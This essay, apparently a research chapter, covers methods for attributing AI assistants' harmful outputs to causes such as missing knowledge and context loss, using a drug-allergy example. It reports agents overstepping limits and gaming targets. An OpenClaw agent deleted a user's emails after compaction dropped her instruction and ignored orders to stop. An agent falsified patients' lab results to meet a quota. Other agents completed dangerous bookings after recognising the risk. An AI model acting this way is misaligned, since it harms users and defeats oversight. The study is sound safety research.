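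Rothman and Greenland conclude that the shares of individual causes can add up to any amount, and they describe an argument that overlooked this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and objected that far less than 40% was left. Their objection was fallacious because the same case of cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos. For the same reason, an investigator who finds that context loss accounts for 80% of a model's harmful outputs can't infer that at most 20% involve a bad goal.

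When each of several causes is sufficient, a real cause can look harmless. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) distinguishes people whose disease an exposure caused from the smaller number who would have stayed healthy throughout the study without it. The rest would have fallen ill anyway through some other combination of causes. Comparing disease rates with and without the exposure reveals only the smaller group, so it can underestimate the exposure's role. Comparing rates of harmful outputs with and without a cause can underestimate that cause's role in the same way.

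Error counts can also mislead. *OR-License* (2026) tests AI agents on operations research, the use of mathematics to plan schedules, deliveries and the like. Wrongly stated fixed constraints made up 42.7% of the errors it recorded for Claude Opus 5. The paper uses such figures as a guide to what needs correcting, not as shares of the probability of failure. A project with three errors may still fail if any one of them remains, so removing 42.7% of the errors need not prevent 42.7% of the failures.

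A real case can mix the two patterns. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes an earlier analysis that identified 16 possible responses to two causes. Two causes can be present or absent in four combinations, and the outcome may or may not occur in each, which gives 2⁴ = 16. Four average rates are not enough to determine how common each response is. For instance, the 9-point gap in the allergy case is a net figure, which could mean that 9 runs in 100 need both fixes, or that 12 need both and either fix would be enough in another 3.

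### Entangled errors in an image captioning system

Patterns like these complicated an experiment in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which tested a real program that writes captions for photographs. The program's first component lists words for what it detects in the image. The second, a simple language model that has no access to the image, turns the words into up to 500 possible captions, and the third picks the caption that fits the image best. For 1,000 images, the researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the program, and asked workers to judge the new captions.

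One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The first component gave the word a low score of 0.57, the second built an implausible sentence around it, and the third chose that sentence despite the low score. The researchers concluded that nobody could separate the three contributions to this error. They recommended testing fixes in combination as well as one at a time, because two components may depend on each other so much that fixing either alone has little effect while fixing both brings a large improvement.

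| Components corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain over the original program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Word detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Caption writer | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Caption picker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

The program's designers had expected that improving the word detector would help most, but correcting the caption picker helped more, partly because the components were entangled. After workers corrected the detector's list of activities, the caption writer could still fail to make a sensible sentence from it. In one case it produced "A woman holding an office".

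Even so, the three individual gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which reviews fixes for particular kinds of language-model error, also describes their effects as approximately but not perfectly additive. But an investigator can't assume that effects are additive in a single incident. Over many cases, those where either fix is enough can offset those that need both, so the gains can nearly add up even when the fixes interact strongly in individual cases.

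### Averaging over all the orders

The last row of shares in the allergy example uses the Shapley value, a standard remedy for the dependence on order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among a group's members. Each member gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over all possible orders of joining. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) used the same average to divide economic inequality among its sources.

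For n oracles and a harm rate h, the share of oracle j is

share of j = Σ [ s!(n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ h(S) − h(S and j) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other oracles, including the empty set, and s is the number of oracles in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the oracles in S come before j, and the second is the drop from adding j to those oracles. With two oracles, each oracle's two possible drops have a weight of ½, so missing knowledge gets (15 + 24)/2 = 19.5 points and context loss gets (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5. With three oracles, the weight is ⅓ when j comes first, ⅓ when it comes last, and ⅙ for each of the two ways it can come second.

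*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that no other formula has together. The shares add up to the total change, they do not depend on the order of elimination, and a factor that never has any effect gets a share of zero. The formula is also linear, so the shares for the average harm rate of several conversations are the averages of each conversation's shares. The formula does not explain the residual. In the allergy case, it divides the 30 points that the two oracles remove but does not attribute the other 10.

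Epidemiologists call the same average the "average attributable fraction". Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced it in 1995, along with the "sequential attributable fraction", and *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) restates both in causal terms. A sequential attributable fraction is the further drop in disease when one risk factor is removed after certain others, as a share of the original amount of disease. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) gives an example from Eide and Gefeller's work. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%, so the sequential fraction for dust after smoking was 10.0%.

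A cause's average attributable fraction is the mean of its sequential fractions over all orders, which equals its Shapley value divided by the original rate. In the allergy case, the sequential fraction for missing knowledge is 15/40 = 37.5% if the drug class comes first and 24/40 = 60% if it comes second. The average is about 49%, compared with 26% for context loss.

The Shapley value is a fair compromise between orders, but it doesn't show whether one fix is enough, which matters most for choosing a remedy. In both pure patterns above, each cause gets 20 of the 40 points. But if the harm requires both causes, the hospital can stop it with whichever fix is cheaper, while if either cause is sufficient, it has to pay for both fixes. Only the harm rates for the separate combinations distinguish the two patterns, so an investigator who reports Shapley values should report those rates too.

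Rothman and Greenland's account suggests a deeper objection, that some effects have no true division among their causes. In their example, a strain of fowl develops yellow shanks if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it. A farmer who keeps only that strain but feeds some birds white corn will think the trait depends on diet. Both the genes and the corn are necessary, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to assign each a share of the causation. A Shapley value would split the credit equally, but that split would only be a convention.

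Whether the convention is useful depends on what the shares are for. Eide's thesis *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (2008) lists uses for them that include predicting the effect of preventive measures and dividing legal responsibility for a disease. If a hospital and its software supplier had to divide the cost of a harmful recommendation, an average that favours neither order would be a sensible starting point. But a hospital deciding what to install should look up the harm rate for the combination it is considering, because the average of two orders doesn't describe what would happen in any actual hospital.

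### What the full set of combinations costs

To calculate exact Shapley values, an investigator has to test every combination of oracles. With n oracles there are 2ⁿ combinations, while successive elimination tests only n + 1 of them. At 1,000 runs per combination, three oracles take 8,000 runs instead of 4,000, and ten take 1,024,000 instead of 11,000. The number of possible orders grows even faster, to more than 3.6 million for ten oracles, but the same 1,024 harm rates are enough to calculate the shares for every order.

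Researchers have tested every combination when the number of components is small. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on failures. A small model, Llama 3 8B, ran every module at first. The researchers then replaced it with the model they wanted to test in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules, and calculated Shapley values from the agent's success rates. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the same idea to separate blocks of an agent's written instructions. Each combination requires running the agent on a set of test tasks, so the paper also compares ways to approximate the exact values with less computation.

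One such approximation uses a random sample of the orders. Ferguson and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 orders for attributable fractions, but they calculate the effect of each order from a statistical model of data they already have. With ten oracles, 1,000 random orders would pass through nearly all of the 1,024 combinations, so an investigator who has to run a language model for each combination would save almost no runs. Twenty orders would need at most 182 combinations but would give less precise results. Audoly and colleagues suggest treating related factors as one group. For example, an investigator could supply five pharmacological facts together and separate them only if the group proves important.

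A check that needs fewer combinations is to test each oracle alone and then remove each in turn from the complete set. For ten oracles this takes 22 combinations, including the unchanged case and the complete set, and it measures each oracle's effect when applied first and when applied last. If the two figures are close for every oracle, the order probably matters little. If they differ widely for some oracles, the investigator can test those in further combinations.

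### When a fixed order is defensible

Sometimes only one order makes sense. For instance, Rakhsha and colleagues could delete the earlier turns of a game only after giving the model the current state, so an average over all orders would have included some they could not run.

A fixed order is also reasonable when one cause influences another. Mason and Tu discuss smoking in pregnancy, which can lead to low birth weight and so raise the risk of intellectual disability. They put smoking first, so that its share includes the harm it does through low birth weight, and the share for birth weight covers only what remains. Similarly, if an agent loses an instruction early in a task and therefore writes a bad plan, restoring the instruction may also correct the plan. Supplying a good plan first would attribute the problem to planning, even though it began with the lost instruction.

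A decision may also determine the order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* notes that sequential fractions can be useful when health authorities introduce measures one at a time. Similarly, if a hospital has already approved a permanent allergy list and is considering a drug database, the relevant comparison is between 34% and 10%. The database is then worth 24 points, regardless of its value in a hospital without the list.

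Whatever the reason for the order, the investigator should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise it would be easy to pick the order that makes a favoured explanation look largest. If there is no good reason to prefer one order, it is useful to at least repeat the analysis in reverse. With two oracles, this takes only one extra set of runs. In the allergy case, it would show that the share for missing knowledge ranges from 15 to 24 points depending on the order. Audoly and colleagues commend an economic study that presented one order in its main text and checked the results against several others.

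## Testing for missing knowledge

In the allergy case, supplying the drug's class lowered the harm rate by 15 or 24 points, depending on the order of the steps. Calling that drop "missing knowledge" assumes that the list of penicillins gave the assistant information it could not have supplied itself. This assumption needs its own tests, because a model's knowledge can fail in three ways: the model may never have stored the fact during training, it may have stored the fact but not recall it when needed, or it may recall the fact and act against it.

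Only the first two count as missing knowledge. An assistant that recalls the drug's class and still recommends the drug has some other problem, such as a lost allergy record or a misgeneralized goal. To test for missing knowledge, an investigator can supply the fact and measure the harm rate, ask for the fact directly in several wordings, and check whether the model produced the fact during the harmful run.

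| Where knowledge fails | Harm rate when the fact is supplied | Answers to direct questions | States the fact in the harmful run | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Falls | Wrong in every wording | No | Training on the fact, or a drug database |
| Stored but not recalled | Falls | Right in some wordings, or only after reasoning | No | A step that makes the model look for the fact, or a database |
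| Recalled but not used | May fall, because the fact acts as a reminder | Right | Often | Depends on why the model ignored it |

The first column of results is nearly the same for all three, so the knowledge oracle cannot separate them by itself.

### Asking for the fact

To test whether the model has stored a fact and can recall it, the investigator opens a new conversation and asks, for example, whether amoxicillin-clavulanate contains a penicillin. One wrong answer proves little, since a different wording might have produced the right one. Under the rule in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), if any equivalent wording produces the correct answer, the model can reach the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, and a simple change to the prompt may be enough. If no wording does, the model probably needs retraining or an outside source.

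The rule can credit a model with knowledge it lacks, because with enough wordings one will succeed by luck. A model that guesses right 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts. It is therefore better to ask each wording many times and require a majority of correct answers. A yes-or-no question also needs comparison drugs that contain no penicillin, such as azithromycin, to catch a model that answers yes whatever the drug. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) found such a model when they asked about cancer drugs in *From Mutation to Medication*. Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed 81.4% of drugs that the patient's mutation made ineffective and 82.3% of drugs that it made effective.

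A model's confidence cannot replace these questions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents errors that models make with high certainty even though they know the right answer.

### Google's study of storage and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They used a language model to write ten questions about each fact, then checked the questions by hand.

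To test storage, which they call encoding, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average. The model had either to continue the sentence or to answer a question about it. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two followed the order of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model answered each question eight times, and its grade was

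g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 for at least one of the two storage tasks. It knows the fact only if g is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues asked the recall questions with and without "thinking", meaning that the model reasons before it answers. The combinations give five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
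|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model may have worked the answer out from other facts, or the storage test may have missed something.

The researchers profiled 13 models from the Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 families, using about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures grew, peaking at 40% without thinking and 33% with thinking. Some growth is expected, because a model can only fail to recall facts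 it has stored, but larger size alone did not solve the problem.

Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reversed questions were also harder for almost every model, except when the model only had to pick the answer from a list. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most a fifth of the facts that they had not encoded.

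The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that answers both direct questions and misses one reversed question therefore has a "recall failure", even if no user would ask the reversed one. Calderon and colleagues chose the strict standard because they think knowledge should not depend on how a question is worded. They also caution that the results may not carry over from Wikipedia to other material.

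For the hospital, the direction of the question matters more than the exact percentages. When a doctor asks for a pneumonia drug, the assistant has to go from the disease to a drug, and the doctor hasn't asked what the drug contains. An assistant that correctly classifies amoxicillin-clavulanate when asked may still fail to recall its class when recommending it. The investigator should also ask which common antibiotics contain a penicillin and which drugs are unsuitable for a patient with a penicillin allergy. If the assistant succeeds only when it reasons first, requiring it to check each drug's class could help more than further pharmacology training.

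### Breaking the question up

A prescription depends on several facts at once, so a natural next step is to ask for them separately. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, studied this with nine models and 1,433 questions that need more than one fact. One question asked which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models had no access to a search engine and answered in three ways:

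- directly
- with all the sub-questions laid out in one prompt
- one sub-question at a time, in separate calls

The researchers checked every breakdown by hand, so a bad plan could not explain a wrong answer. In terms of successive elimination, they supplied a planning oracle but no facts.

The plan helped the weaker models a great deal. On Bamboogle, Qwen2.5-72B answered 31.7% of questions correctly when asked directly and 58.5% with the sub-questions in one prompt. Putting the sub-questions in one prompt changed GPT-5.1's accuracy by between −1.2 and +3.2 points across six tests, and asking them in separate calls lowered it on five of the six. In about 67% of failures, the direct and the decomposed answers were both wrong. Madhwal and colleagues call these failures knowledge gaps, but Google's results suggest that some may be recall failures, because neither way of asking restores the context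 in which the model learned the fact. Error counts often don't separate the two. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) rephrased their questions to avoid accidental errors, but they also counted wrong answers without separately testing whether the model had stored the fact.

Decomposition was more useful for finding fragile answers. When the direct and decomposed answers disagreed, the direct answer was often wrong, so the researchers had the model reply "I don't know" in those cases. With Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, this method caught 90% of the wrong answers, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%.

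On one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers were 50 times as likely to come with agreement as with disagreement, but that ratio mainly reflects how often the two answers agree. A model whose answers agree 98% of the time would have a ratio of 49 even if agreement had nothing to do with accuracy. A better measure is the probability that the method ranks a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, which would be 0.5 by chance. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so disagreement was a useful but far from reliable warning. The method also misses any error that the model repeats in both answers.

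In the allergy case, the investigator could ask the assistant which drug it would choose, what class that drug belongs to, and which allergies the patient has. A wrong answer to the second question suggests missing knowledge, and a wrong answer to the third suggests context loss. If the assistant answers all three correctly but still recommends a penicillin in response to the original request, it can state the facts but fails to combine them. Because the separate questions draw attention to the allergy, they show which facts the assistant can produce, but not which ones it considered when it made the recommendation.

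### Recognizing a harm and proceeding

Models often fail to use knowledge they have. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately asked for the fact that ruled each candidate in or out. For one version of Claude, 60.66% of the wrong choices came on questions where it gave both facts correctly when asked separately. Complete ignorance accounted for at most 5.50% of the errors.

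Ashrafi and Daneshjou found that this gap differs greatly between models. They used 312 cases in which an expert-maintained database records that a tumour's mutation makes a drug ineffective. In separate calls, they asked each of seven models whether the mutation caused resistance and whether the drug was suitable. They counted even a weak recommendation, such as "consider", as an endorsement.

| Model | Cases where it said the mutation causes resistance | Endorsed the drug in those cases | Endorsed the drug where it said it did not know |
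|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 276 | 78.3% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o | 228 | 60.5% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 209 | 42.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | 9.9% | 58.9% |

Claude Opus 5 mostly acted in line with the knowledge it could state. GPT-4o-mini affirmed the resistance more often than any other model but still usually endorsed the drug, so teaching it more about mutations would probably help little. The comparison shows only a correlation, because the cases a model knows may differ in difficulty from the cases it doesn't know.

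Separate calls can't establish what a model had recognized when it acted, so evidence from the same run is better. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1–9.1% of cancer questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence in a study of agents that operate a computer. In one task, an agent had to book a spa session for a client. One page listed the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another recorded that the client was pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. No page mentioned the conflict. Each dangerous task also had a harmless version, such as one with the tub at 32 °C, so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

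When the researchers showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, models with thinking switched on answered "stop" for 90–97% of the dangerous tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. As agents, the same models completed 18–51% of the dangerous bookings, and in 81–89% of those cases they had answered "stop" to the question. One DeepSeek model wrote the conflict into its reasoning in 81–87% of its harmful runs before confirming. Thus, when models with thinking on did harm, they had usually recognized the problem. With thinking switched off, another DeepSeek model almost never mentioned the decisive fact before doing harm.

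The newest proprietary models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 made none of the dangerous bookings, though it completed only 78.4% of the harmless ones.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognized their own violations afterwards. They gave 12 models tasks with a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. One agent rewrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients to reach a recruitment quota. When the 11 models that had committed violations were later asked to judge their own runs, they rated between 61% and 96% of those violations as unethical.

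But asking for an ethical judgement is a cue. Zhou and colleagues tested this by stopping agents on the last page before confirmation and asking whether to go ahead. When the decisive fact was in an email the agent had read earlier, the agent answered "stop" in only 2–14% of the dangerous tasks. Testing recognition with all the pages side by side therefore overstates what an agent has in view when it acts. To classify a failure as "recalled but not used", an investigator needs a statement of the fact from the harmful run itself, though even that doesn't prove the classification is right.

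### Why a supplied fact can work without informing

These results show the main flaw of a knowledge oracle. A list of penicillins just before the doctor's request is a hint, like the allergy reminder, and the assistant may even read it as an instruction to avoid those drugs. The harm rate can therefore fall even if the assistant already knew that every drug on the list was a penicillin.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou showed how large this effect can be by quoting each model's own earlier answer about resistance back to it, which added no outside information. GPT-4o's endorsement of ineffective drugs fell from 54.2% to 6.7%. Supplying the experts' evidence lowered it only to 17.6%. An investigator who had only supplied the evidence might have concluded that GPT-4o lacked it, even though reminding the model of its own answer worked better.

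Control conditions help separate these effects. The simplest replaces the fact with irrelevant text of the same length. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models allocated medical treatment between two patients, and telling them whether each patient's case number was odd or even caused no systematic change. But irrelevant text can sometimes do harm. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports that solutions to unrelated problems lowered a model's accuracy by about 16 points, and that the effect of solutions to the right problem was not clearly different.

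For a closer control, Ashrafi and Daneshjou kept the topic but replaced the evidence of resistance with a true statement that a different mutation of the same gene makes a drug effective. GPT-4o's endorsement rate then fell only to 44.6%, so most of its drop with the real evidence was due to the content of that evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 29.5% to 4.5% with the substitute and to 6.1% with the real evidence, so its drop doesn't show whether it lacked the fact.

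Giving a model false information tests how far it defers to whatever the prompt contains. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it had concluded the opposite in cases where it had correctly recognized resistance, its endorsement rate rose from 60.5% to 95.2%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 9.9% to 17.6%, which could be due to chance. If a model follows false statements that contradict what it knows, the fact that it also follows a true one is poor evidence that it lacked that knowledge.

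The position of the fact also matters. Zhou and colleagues placed the same warning sentence in different parts of a task. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did harm in 78% of runs with no warning, 58% with the warning in an email on the screen, and 14% when the user's instruction quoted that email. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) likewise found that a condition can have more influence when it is in the same prompt as the task than when it is in a separate one.

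### The controls in the allergy case

The investigator can apply all of these controls to copies of the original conversation, where no doctor will see the false version. The irrelevant text is a list of clinic opening hours as long as the list of penicillins. The false list has the heading "common antibiotics that contain a penicillin", but it names azithromycin, doxycycline and other drugs that contain none, and leaves out amoxicillin-clavulanate. Suppose 1,000 runs of each version give these results:

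| Text added to the conversation | Harm rate | Drop from the unchanged case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | |
| True list, just before the request | 25% | 15 points |
| Clinic opening hours, just before the request | 38% | 2 points |
| False list, just before the request | 32% | 8 points |
| True list, at the start of the conversation | 35% | 5 points |

The 2-point drop with the opening hours is within the margin of error, so extra text alone can't explain the 15-point drop with the true list. The false list removes 8 points even though it contains no correct facts about any drug. Its heading probably reminded the assistant to consider penicillins, and the assistant then relied on its own knowledge of which drugs contain one. The false list may also have misled the assistant in other runs, so the reminder alone could remove more than 8 points. If the true list carries the same reminder, at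 most about 7 of its 15 points come from the facts on it, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The early list is harder to interpret because it contains the same facts as the late one but reduces harm by 10 points less. The late list may work partly as an instruction, or the assistant may lose track of the early list just as it lost track of the allergy. Asking the assistant to repeat the list at the end of the conversation would show whether the text is still available, but not whether it still influences the recommendation.

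Another check is to repeat the conversation with a patient who has no allergy. Amoxicillin-clavulanate may be a good choice for that patient, so if the true list makes the assistant avoid it there too, the list is acting as a general warning. Ashrafi and Daneshjou made the equivalent comparison with drugs that suited the patient's mutation. Evidence raised endorsement of those drugs in six of the seven models, so the evidence had not simply made them more cautious.

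Finally, suppose the assistant classifies amoxicillin-clavulanate correctly in 98 of 100 new conversations, across several wordings. Then it has stored the fact, and any part of the 7 points attributed to missing knowledge must come from a failure to recall it. The hospital would gain little from retraining the assistant on drug classes. A simpler change to test first would be requiring the assistant to name each drug's class before it recommends a drug.

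## Testing for context loss

Restating the allergy just before the doctor's request lowered the harm rate by 6 or 15 points, depending on whether the assistant already had the list of penicillins. The drop alone doesn't explain why the first mention of the allergy failed, because "context loss" covers three conditions. The software may have removed the allergy from the context by cutting off or summarizing the early messages. The allergy may have still been in the context, but the assistant overlooked it. Or the assistant may have considered the allergy but given more weight to later text, such as its own praise of the drug.

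Three changes to the conversation help to separate these conditions:

| Condition | Put the allergy back where it first stood | Restate it last | Replace the other text with neutral text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Harm falls | Harm falls | No change |
| Neglected | Nothing to put back | Harm falls | Little change |
| Outweighed | Nothing to put back | Harm usually falls | Harm falls |

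Restating the allergy helps in every row, so it can't distinguish the conditions alone. The replacement text has to be as long as the original because deleting text also shortens the context, which can fix neglect. Rakhsha and colleagues' history pruning, for example, removed distracting turns and shortened the context at the same time.

An investigator can check the first condition without an experiment if the software logs the exact text the model received. That text can differ from the conversation on the doctor's screen, which usually remains complete after the software shortens the model's copy. An investigator who reruns the complete conversation accidentally restores the mention of the allergy, and may then find a low harm rate and dismiss the failure as bad luck.

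### When a summary drops an instruction

Agents that work for hours fill their context windows. The software around them then usually has a language model summarize the older context, a step called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete from her inbox, but not to act until she said so. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue explained that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails and carried on while Yue typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

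The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them.

Yue blamed the lost instruction, but that diagnosis may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction also does not explain why the agent ignored the later orders to stop, unless the software held those messages until the agent had finished.

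In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and a similar instruction. When the context passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the software compacted it and a scripted user told the agent to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30. When the user's first message after compaction restated the rule, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

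Successive elimination attributes 17 of the 30 points to context loss, leaving 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time. These agents had the rule in their context, so its absence can't have caused these failures.

Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 followed a summary that had dropped the rule. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the 75 sessions without the rule and in 8% of the 25 sessions with it. However, Wang and colleagues ran these 100 sessions from only 20 summaries, continuing each one five times, so they compared just 15 summaries without the rule to five with it. They also had no sessions that went past the same point with the full history, so the length of the task may have contributed to the deletions.

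*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests restoring a lost rule more directly. Chen gave seven models rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break the rule. No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

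Chen then edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Because the two versions differ only in the rule, this is strong evidence that its absence caused the violations. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule when given the full history, but that history was only 5,900 tokens long, so this is weak evidence about whether the model neglects rules in long contexts.

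The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An investigator should therefore keep the summary fixed while testing other causes and record which model wrote it.

Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model could know only from its context. Violations rose by 50 points for company rules, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for rules against acts that models often refuse because of their training, such as reading out secret keys. Compaction had no effect when the company rule was in a system prompt that the software preserved.

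The summarizing model's instructions are only part of the problem. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt from Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, which includes an explicit request for constraints and user preferences. In Wang and colleagues' tests of other summarizing prompts and methods, only 17% of such constraints survived on average. Even with a prompt written specifically to preserve them, fewer than 40% survived in ordinary chats.

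Whether a constraint survived summarization depended heavily on where the user had stated it. With the best open-weight summarizer on one set of agent tasks, 36% of constraints survived when they were stated at the start of a 100,000-token context, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% by having a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of constraints, which the software attached to every summary. A permanent allergy list in the hospital's system prompt works the same way.

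### Safety in long contexts

Information can lose its effect without being deleted. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which instructions not to do something lost their effect as conversations grew longer, while instructions to do something persisted. Gamage attributed the loss to diluted attention. This pattern matters for safety rules because they are often prohibitions.

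Refusals change less predictably. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without the extra text and almost 40% with the maximum amount. Grok 4 Fast began at about 80% and refused less as the text grew. The abstract gives Grok's final rate as about 10%, but the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

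A falling refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm, because at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. An investigator should therefore count completed harmful actions and run harmless versions of the task to check whether the model can still complete them at that length. These refusals also came from the models' training rather than a rule in the context, so their rate measures something slightly different from the loss of an instruction.

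For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, extra text also impaired performance sooner when it came after the task than when it came before. The amount of text was the same, but text after the task separated it from the point where the agent had to act. In the allergy case, fifty pages of laboratory values between the allergy and the request could have the same effect.

### The same task in one message or several

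*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2026, has the clearest design for separating the effects of wording from those of conversation structure. The researchers split each of about 600 tasks into small pieces of information. One arithmetic problem is about how long a child needs to make 60 snowballs. The first piece is the question of when he will be ready, and others give his speed, his target and the rate at which snowballs melt.

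They then presented each task in three ways:

- at once, in its original wording
- as one joined list of all the pieces
- spread over several turns, with at most one new piece in each

The joined list has the same wording as the pieces but arrives in a single message. A drop from the original to the list therefore measures the effect of rewording, and a further drop from the list to the spread version measures the effect of spreading the pieces across turns. In the spread version, another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

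The tasks covered programming, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each version of each task, producing over 200,000 conversations. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of each model's score when it received the whole task at once.

| Model | Joined list | Spread over turns |
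|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 57.9 |
| o3 | 98.1 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.1 | 64.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.4 | 65.9 |
| Average of all 15 | about 95 | 61 |

Rewording therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 39-point average drop, and splitting the task across turns accounts for the other 34. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the multi-turn version, where a model could answer after each turn and its best answer counted. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex tasks, splitting each task across just two messages lowered GPT-4o's low-end score from 81 to 38.

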